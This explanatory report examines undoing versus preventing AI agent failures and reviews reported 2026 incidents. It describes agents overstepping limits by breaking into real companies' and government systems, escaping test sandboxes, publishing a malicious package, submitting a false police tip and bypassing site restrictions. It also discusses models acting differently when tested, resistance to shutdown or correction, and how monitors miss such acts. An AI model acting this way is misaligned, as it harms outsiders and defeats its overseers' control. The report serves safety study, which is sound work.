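The study also tested a preventive measure, in which a second model reviewed each action beforehand and rejected those it considered unsafe. GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks with this review than without it, while a smaller model completed about as many either way. These results don't show that rescue is better than prevention, because the study counted completed tasks and not harm. A reviewer that blocks one disastrous command may be well worth having even if it also blocks ten harmless ones and so reduces the number of tasks completed.

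Errors were also unusually easy for the agents in these tests to detect, because a program reported after every submission that something was wrong. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier gets no such message. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by adding a reviewer that checks the agent's progress at intervals, and more often when things look doubtful, even if the agent hasn't asked for help. The reviewer then looks for the latest checkpoint from before the trouble began, to save as much good work as possible. This method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested. It also keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt separate from claims about the current situation, because a claim such as "I have already renamed the file" is false after a rewind.

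*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that restore an agent's conversation and progress, those that restore its project files, and those that restore a whole virtual computer with its running programs. Hermes, which restores files, by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out any file larger than 10 MB, so it may not be able to undo the early steps of a long task or recover a large database. The paper also reports that a restored system can still treat an outdated safety check as passed, so it is sensible to repeat the checks after every restore.

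### Compensating actions and their limits

Compensating actions come from database research in the 1980s. Programmers split a long transaction into steps and write a compensating action for each one. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first, in that order. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes two recent systems that apply this to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the workflow, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of everything done so far.

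Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, checks whether an action can be reversed before the agent takes it. For each tool that changes something, a person records what would reverse the change, how certain that is and what would be lost. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR assembles a sequence of reversing steps and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal with 90% confidence scores 0.9. With the same confidence, a cancellation that loses a fifth of the value scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Actions with irreversible or external effects score 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

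The researchers tested a version of POLAR that blocks every irreversible action, using six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In the shop, one model lost 0.24. Customers often want something irreversible, and a capable agent usually gets it right, so blocking every such action prevents more good work than bad. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocking averted. POLAR can also ask the customer to confirm, which would probably prevent less good work, but the researchers report no comparable results for that version.

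Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The agent may act on its own if the action has no effect, or if it can fully restore the earlier state and reports the action afterwards. If someone can compensate for the action at a known cost, the agent should ask first or stay within an approved budget. If recovery would need outside help or unlimited effort, it should ask every time. It should never take an irreversible action on its own authority. Sending content to outsiders counts as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message.

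They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115, or 57%, irreversible. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others were stricter. One difficulty is that the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. An undo command therefore doesn't justify letting an agent act alone until someone has tested it under the conditions in which the agent will work.

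### An agent that edits files, sends emails and makes payments

A hypothetical small firm has an agent that does all three. The firm keeps old versions of its files for 30 days and holds outgoing emails for an hour. The figures below are assumptions, but they show how the reversal method, the time limit and the remaining cost determine which errors the firm has to prevent rather than undo.

| Action | Reversal method | Time limit | Cost left after reversal |
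|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore the old version, merging any later edits | 30 days | $5 |
| Send a routine email | Cancel it during the hold | 1 hour | $1 |
| Email customers' records to an outsider | Cancel it during the hold | 1 hour | $1 |
| Pay a regular supplier | Ask for a refund or credit | About 30 days, until the next invoice | $20 |
| Pay an unfamiliar account | Ask the bank to recall the money | Perhaps a few hours, until the recipient moves it | $100 |

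Suppose 1% of actions of each kind are mistakes. The firm could have a person approve an action beforehand, which costs $3 in working time and catches 80% of mistakes. The harm formula then gives the expected harm of one action without approval and how much of that harm approval would prevent.

| Action | Loss if reversal fails | Chance that reversal fails | Expected harm | Harm prevented by approval |
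|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | $200 | 2% | $0.09 | $0.07 |
| Send a routine email | $20 | 90% | $0.18 | $0.14 |
| Email customers' records to an outsider | $10,000 | 90% | $90 | $72 |
| Pay a regular supplier | $5,000 | 5% | $2.69 | $2.15 |
| Pay an unfamiliar account | $5,000 | 80% | $40 | $32 |

Approval is worth $3 only for the customers' records and the unfamiliar account. The two payments involve the same sum and error rate, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from how often the firm can get its money back. The margin for the regular supplier is narrow, because approval would be worth $3 there too if more than about 7% of refund requests failed, instead of 5%.

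Irreversibility alone doesn't justify requiring a person's approval. A wrong routine email is as hard to recall as a leak of customers' records, but it matters far less. Waghmare and Sufi's default policy would require a person to authorise both, because their classes measure only whether an action can be undone. They acknowledge that the classes don't replace a judgement of how serious an action is.

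Better rescue would help with payments to the unfamiliar account but wouldn't make approval unnecessary. If the firm held these payments for a day and this cut the chance that a reversal fails from 80% to 20%, the expected harm would fall from $40 to about $11. Approval would still prevent almost $9 of that. A longer hold on the emails with customers' records helps only if somebody reads the queue, and that person is then in effect approving the emails.

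The firm can also change the order of the agent's work. If the agent corrects an invoice, emails it and then pays it, the correction can no longer be fully reversed once the email arrives. If the agent prepares all three steps and waits, the firm can still discard everything, and one approval covers all three. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene in an agent's work. A control system can pause the work, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, or modify, defer or roll back an action, but only rollback can remedy something the agent has already done.

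Too many approval requests also burden the person who has to answer them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent and checked where their rules would have stopped it to ask for approval. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, the rules would have interrupted 651 at least once. A person who has to approve that much routine work may well stop reading the requests, and approval would then no longer catch 80% of mistakes.

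### Whether easy undo makes users less careful

A company that trusts its backups may check its agent less, which can cancel the benefit of better rescue. Undo is meant to give agents some extra freedom. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, for example, an agent can edit a file without asking permission after the system has saved a copy. The danger is greater if the agent gets the same freedom to take actions that nobody can reverse.

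The evidence that undo makes users less careful is thin. Fortune (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code erased a live system, including a database with years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation with wrong information about what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his cloud provider, AWS, and now pays AWS 10% more (*How I Dropped Our Production Database*). He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. His account is evidence that he gave the agent too much freedom, but not that he did so because he expected to be able to undo its actions.

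Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agents' failures. The figures could be this high because the ability to undo actions had made companies bolder, or simply because their agents made many mistakes.

Waghmare and Sufi's replay gives a more specific reason for caution. Saving copies beforehand made 15 file edits restorable, so the rules no longer required approval for them. Fourteen of these edits were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to find. In simulation, the saved copies restored every file exactly, so the edits themselves would have done no lasting damage. But a person would have had 14 fewer chances to notice that something was wrong. Dropping an approval because an action is reversible also removes a chance to detect a problem, and the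 company may need that chance to stop whatever the agent does next.

A direct test would give an undo feature to a random half of an agent's users and compare what the two halves allow the agent to do. Waghmare and Sufi call for live trials of permission policies, which could include such a comparison. Until then, a cautious company can give an agent more freedom only for actions the company has practised reversing. Technical controls have to enforce that limit, because PocketOS's agent found a token that let it delete a database, whether or not anyone had meant to give it that power.

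## AI agents that acted on outside systems in 2026

After agents deleted their databases, the companies could recover them because they owned the data and somebody had kept a copy. During 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also acted on outsiders' computers, mostly during the developers' own tests. The developers often took weeks or months to notice.

Six cases have enough published dates to show how long each part of the rescue took. Anthropic found three break-ins in July, and the earliest start date it gives for any of them is April.

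| What the agent did | Began | Developer found it | Owner told | What stopped or reversed it | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Nothing; repairs began in September | Copies of non-public statistics and file names |
| OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face | July | About a week later | Already knew | Containment before OpenAI noticed | Intrusion into live systems |
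| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | April–July | 24 July | 27 July | Nothing | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | April–July | 24 July | 27 July | The package registry, after about an hour | 15 systems ran it and one company lost credentials |
| Anthropic research model broke into another company | April–July | 24 July | 27 July | The model itself | Intrusion into a live application |
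| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | A spam filter | A false entry in police records |

The developer's own monitoring did not stop the agent in any of these cases. Monitoring may have stopped other attempts at once, and companies have little reason to publish those. The list also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so typical detection delays may be longer than in these cases.

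### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early in the morning of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

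OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later during a daily check. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

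The agent copied the data within hours, so a faster review of the logs wouldn't have kept it private. But the flaw that let the agent in went unconfirmed for 88 days, and anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it. If OpenAI had written to the agency on 12 August, this period could have been about four weeks shorter.

The remaining harm seems small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the agent had written files to a government server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI's public account didn't support this. But in an email to the agency that came out later, OpenAI said the model had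 created a small test file on the server and read it back. A system's owner needs such details to know what to check and clean up.

Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the breach may also have affected three other government systems.

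### One company's disclosure as another's alarm

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The cluster may reflect which logs OpenAI searched, so it doesn't show that the company's agents behaved worse in those months.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, explains that OpenAI was testing the maximum hacking ability of several models. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after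 the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three break-ins by 24 July. Two of the three affected organisations replied quickly, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these break-ins could have stayed hidden for much longer.

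OpenAI was less open about an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki in a way that closely resembled the Hugging Face attack (Nolan, 2026). The company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. If OpenAI knew before July, disclosing the takeover early might have led Anthropic to search sooner.

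### What Anthropic's search missed

All three of Anthropic's break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

In four runs, Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. This apparent rescue of its own mistake may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the run, it continued the attack most of the time.

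The first search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting records for METR to review, Anthropic found test runs that the search had left out. One contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out about seven months earlier, in January. The model had been unable to abort its task before it broke into other companies' systems, so a working way to abort might have prevented the incident.

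Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A quick scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others of similar severity, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many. It would be stronger if the reviewer hadn't been another copy of Claude, which may share the blind spots of the models it was checking.

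Reporting quickly also had a drawback, because the first explanation had to be revised. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that they had been reckless. But the people whose systems an agent has entered mainly need to know what it did, and a developer can tell them that before understanding why the agent did it.

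### Rescue by the recipients

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip during a test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about an unsolved killing, where the model filled in the form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it claimed to remember someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

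Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then there was little left to rescue, because according to police records the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

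The spam filter prevented harm by blocking the tip, but it wasn't designed to judge evidence. It could just as easily have let the tip through, and a detective might have spent days looking for a suspect who didn't exist. A developer that looked only at the outcome would mistakenly credit its own safeguards.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for its fictional target to install. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, weeks or months before Anthropic knew it existed, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get into the company's database.

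PyPI therefore prevented further infections but did not reverse those that had already happened. If the 15 downloads were spread evenly over the hour, removing the package after ten minutes would still have left two or three systems infected. To protect everyone, either PyPI would have had to block the upload or Anthropic would have had to stop Claude before it uploaded the package.

Relying on recipients also shifts the burden of rescue to people who never agreed to take part in a test. PyPI can spread the cost of its defences over millions of users, but a small company may have no defences. Even a large agency can be slow, as the unread email at Services Australia shows, and a warning helps little until someone who can act on it sees it.

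### Anthropic's retreat from the live internet

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers the false tip and several similar cases, and sorts them into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the forms included visa applications. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

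The company responded to this slow rescue with prevention. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) likewise reports that the cut covers internal evaluations, so customers' agents still act on the live web.

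Comparing response time with the time it takes for harm to become irreversible shows why this made sense. Anthropic took 81 days to find the tip and tell the police. If that were its mean response time, and an agent's action on a stranger's website took an average of a week to do irreversible harm, the chance of a timely rescue would be about 8%. Raising it to 83% would require a mean response time of 34 hours. Until the company can respond that quickly, cutting the connection protects outsiders far better than searching the logs more often.

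Preventing the break-ins would also have taken little effort. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation makes tests less realistic, and a model may behave differently on the live web. Anthropic has asked other developers to discuss how to weigh realism against the risk.

The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

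Anthropic had already made other changes after the July discoveries. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later paused some training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This counts as rescue if the attempt to escape is itself the failure, but as prevention if the failure is the break-in that would have followed.

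### What developers measure

Error rates are easy to find. A sandbox is meant to isolate an agent from outside systems, and Anthropic tests its models in one it has deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

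These are large improvements. If nobody rescued any of the failures, a fall from 39% to 3.1% would reduce expected harm as much as gaining the ability to rescue 92% of them without any remaining harm. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often stated a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the true improvement may be smaller.

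An error rate also depends on what the developer divides by. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Adding the fourth break-in and dividing by all 481 million records gives one in 69 million. The first figure covers runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, so it is a better measure of the danger of leaving the connection open. The second includes a huge number of tasks in which Claude had no opportunity to break into anything.

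Figures on rescue are scarcer, and readers mostly have to work out detection delays from the dates in individual incident reports. The closest thing to a published figure for the share of failures caught is a test in which Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of the break-ins.

| Monitor | Result on the break-ins |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
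| Safeguards against hacking in Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Safeguards for agents working on their own in Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that review records afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

Three incidents are too few to establish the monitor's catch rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching three out of three is consistent with a true rate as low as 37%. Anthropic also already knew what had happened in these incidents when it ran the test, and future incidents may look different. Models are becoming harder to monitor, so a catch rate measured on one model may be too optimistic for the next.

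Anthropic could get a better estimate by repeatedly running the simulations it has already built, with the monitors and on-duty staff in place. Regularly testing whether safeguards are still running would also help. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that the company hadn't noticed earlier.

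### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, based partly on how likely misalignment is and partly on whether Anthropic would stop the harm. It rates reversible and irreversible threats separately, both as "likely to be mitigated" when they arise inside the company from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts. Mitigation would be only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were pervasive and nobody knew about it.

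In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

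In the harm formula, limited capabilities keep L small. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever p and q are, but only as long as it remains unable to cause one. If METR is right, the next few models could raise the risk considerably even if they misbehave no more often and Anthropic's monitoring doesn't get worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it made no redactions. By early September, Anthropic had announced a separate agreement under which METR is to investigate the four break-ins with much wider access, including to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

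### Incident databases and reporting deadlines

Outsiders comparing developers have to rely largely on public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports and other accounts of harm involving AI, and its entries identify the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those who were harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. METR (2026) plots incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. All three show what can go wrong, but they contain little about how long people took to notice the failure or what they managed to undo.

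Incident databases also record only failures, so researchers can't calculate the error rate, p, from them alone. They can calculate it from a surgical registry because it includes the patients who had no complications. Suppose a database lists 10 incidents in one year and 30 in the next, while the number of tasks that agents perform rises from 1 billion to 5 billion. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per billion tasks to 6. Only the developers and their customers know how many tasks the agents performed.

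Calculating q is harder still because it requires counting the failures that someone caught in time, which rarely reach the news. Airlines solved this problem by putting observers in the cockpit and promising not to punish the crew. AI developers could publish similar figures from their own logs, but a company that searched its logs thoroughly would appear to have more failures than one that didn't.

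Some governments now require developers to report the worst incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets deadlines for reporting "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models, including deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

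| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

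The White House introduced its own reporting requirement in October, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

The deadlines in California and the EU start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another 9 to tell the police. Even if the tip had been serious enough to fall under California's law, 9 days would have met the 15-day limit. OpenAI's wait of at least 29 days in the Medicare case would have exceeded either limit, but California's law probably doesn't cover a breach that injured nobody and exposed only statistics. The reports also go to the authorities, who may not own the systems the agent entered.

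A developer that doesn't search its logs has nothing to report. Regulators could correct this by requiring periodic searches, or by asking for both the date an incident began and the date the developer found it. California already requires reports to include the date of the incident. The state's first public summary is due in January 2027, but it will combine the reports and omit the companies' names.

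## Published model weights and loss of control

When OpenAI and Anthropic noticed their agents misbehaving in 2026, they could stop the agents because they controlled access to the models. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the weights, run them on their own computers and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Models that nobody can recall

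Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. They point out that a developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't withdraw them after publication. After release, the developer can't see how people use the model, block those who abuse it or return everyone to an earlier version. It can publish a correction, but each user has to choose to install it.

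How much a correction helps depends on who causes the harm. If a model sometimes gives a wrong drug dose, and 9,000 of the 10,000 clinics running it install the corrected version, accidents fall by about 90%. But if the fault is that the model helps people write malicious software, attackers will keep the old version, and the correction prevents almost none of the harm.

Attackers can also remove the safeguards in published weights. Some developers train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the best of these methods. One skilled team can then publish the altered model for people who couldn't have altered it themselves.

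Developers can't withdraw model weights after publishing them, so people have to rely on prevention before release and on whatever others can do afterwards. Not every release is an irreversible failure, because publishing a harmless model does no damage, however many copies exist. Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, and let hospitals and security teams run a model without sending their data to another company.

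Prevention can start with the training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The company kept general coding skills and claims that the model rivals top American ones at coding (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Studies that Tse and colleagues cite found that models trained on filtered data resist later malicious training far better than models patched after training. The protection is incomplete because someone can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

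A developer can also decide not to publish a model's weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, set conditions for this decision in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each model with the strongest published model and with leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. If a model reaches the global frontier in any of these areas, DeepSeek won't publish the weights without documented evidence of a safety margin. It will also test models without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters don't come with the download.

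A wide margin makes sense because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences. If DeepSeek is too cautious, users wait a few months for a model, but if it publishes too early, no later decision can fix the mistake. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis, so outsiders may be unable to tell how wide the margin is. Comparing each model with those already available has a further weakness, since ten releases that each raise a risk by 10% look modest individually but together multiply it by 2.6.

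### Adapting society to models already in circulation

When the developer can't withdraw a model, the people it affects have to respond. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as anything that reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it, and divides it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make staff addresses harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). Only defence and remedy count as rescue, because avoidance is prevention by someone other than the developer.

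Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on the models themselves to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls on models also block good uses, because a virologist and a bioterrorist may ask similar questions.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, gives road safety as a precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of cars until about 1970, then fell even as the number of cars kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The precedent is encouraging about what adaptation can achieve, but people had been dying in cars for decades before the numbers fell. The comparison is also limited because one crash doesn't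 make the next car more dangerous.

Some supporters of resilience go further and oppose most attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models has already spread, so restrictions would have to become ever more intrusive. A model can't determine whether a persuasive email it writes will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check for suspicious patterns and a bank can question an unusual payment. Security teams also need capable models to find flaws before attackers do. If only a few companies have powerful models, a single theft or failed safeguard can expose everyone, because nobody has built other defences.

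The case for spreading powerful models widely is strong for fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, where defenders already have decades of practice. It is weaker for a system that could escape human control. Supporters acknowledge that although spreading these models helps society withstand misuse by people, it would make a hostile superintelligence harder to contain.

There is little direct evidence on how well adaptation to AI works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards, and finds that many are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Other disasters show that one weak point can delay recovery. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work.

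Spending is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Climate is an example of a field that treats adaptation as a substantial part of the work, though the estimate doesn't establish the right share for AI. Companies have little reason to fund resilience because it is a public good, like the preparedness that Mengesha discusses.

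### When the first critical failure may be the last

Adaptation relies on people surviving a failure and learning from it. They might be unable to do so after a loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

The argument's premise is that engineers usually improve a technology by studying its failures, as they did with early submarines, which often flooded or exploded. If a superintelligent AI seized control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the failure. Developers would therefore have to get the first critical case right without having seen one, as Byrnes also argued.

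Smaller failures may come before a catastrophic one, but developers may not recognize them as warnings. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, argues that AI developers have measurements but no theory of which ones signal danger. It compares them to OceanGate, the operator of the *Titan* submersible, which fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors to warn of damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The *Titan* made several more dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

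The case also offers some hope. OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that monitoring alone wasn't enough, and the company fired him. Even without a full theory of carbon fibre, the company could have decided in advance to stop diving after any permanent change in strain. AI developers can set similar limits, but they would need to choose the right measurement, and an AI model, unlike a hull, may behave differently when it is monitored.

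Those who expect useful warnings also argue that organisations don't give an untested system control over anything important. An organisation would withdraw a model that ignored the law to get office supplies long before letting it run a factory. This caution should catch clumsy systems, but not one that behaves well until nobody can revoke its permissions. Small failures are therefore good evidence mainly about faults that look the same however much power a system has, such as carelessness with files.

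### Low stakes and the acceptance of correction

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a condition under which trial and error would be enough. He called a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI.

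Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $5. If the company needs two weeks to notice the pattern, collect corrected examples and retrain the agent, the fault costs $700, and the company can afford to fix the next fault the same way. This approach fails if the agent can transfer the company's entire bank balance, because one decision could bankrupt the company before any retraining.

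If the condition holds, developers need a reliable way to score a model's decisions and must keep training it on the results, but they don't need it to behave well in every new situation. This assumes that the AI systems can't seize resources or corrupt the training process before retraining changes their behaviour, which Christiano recognised as a large assumption. Limits on each agent may not be enough, since many copies of one model can act at once. If a million copies can each spend $100 without approval, a shared fault could cost $100 million in minutes.

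Retraining also assumes that the model won't resist being retrained. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and three colleagues called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it, including attempts to shut it down or change its goals. They thought a capable AI would by default have a reason to resist, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the AI has been switched off or given a different one.

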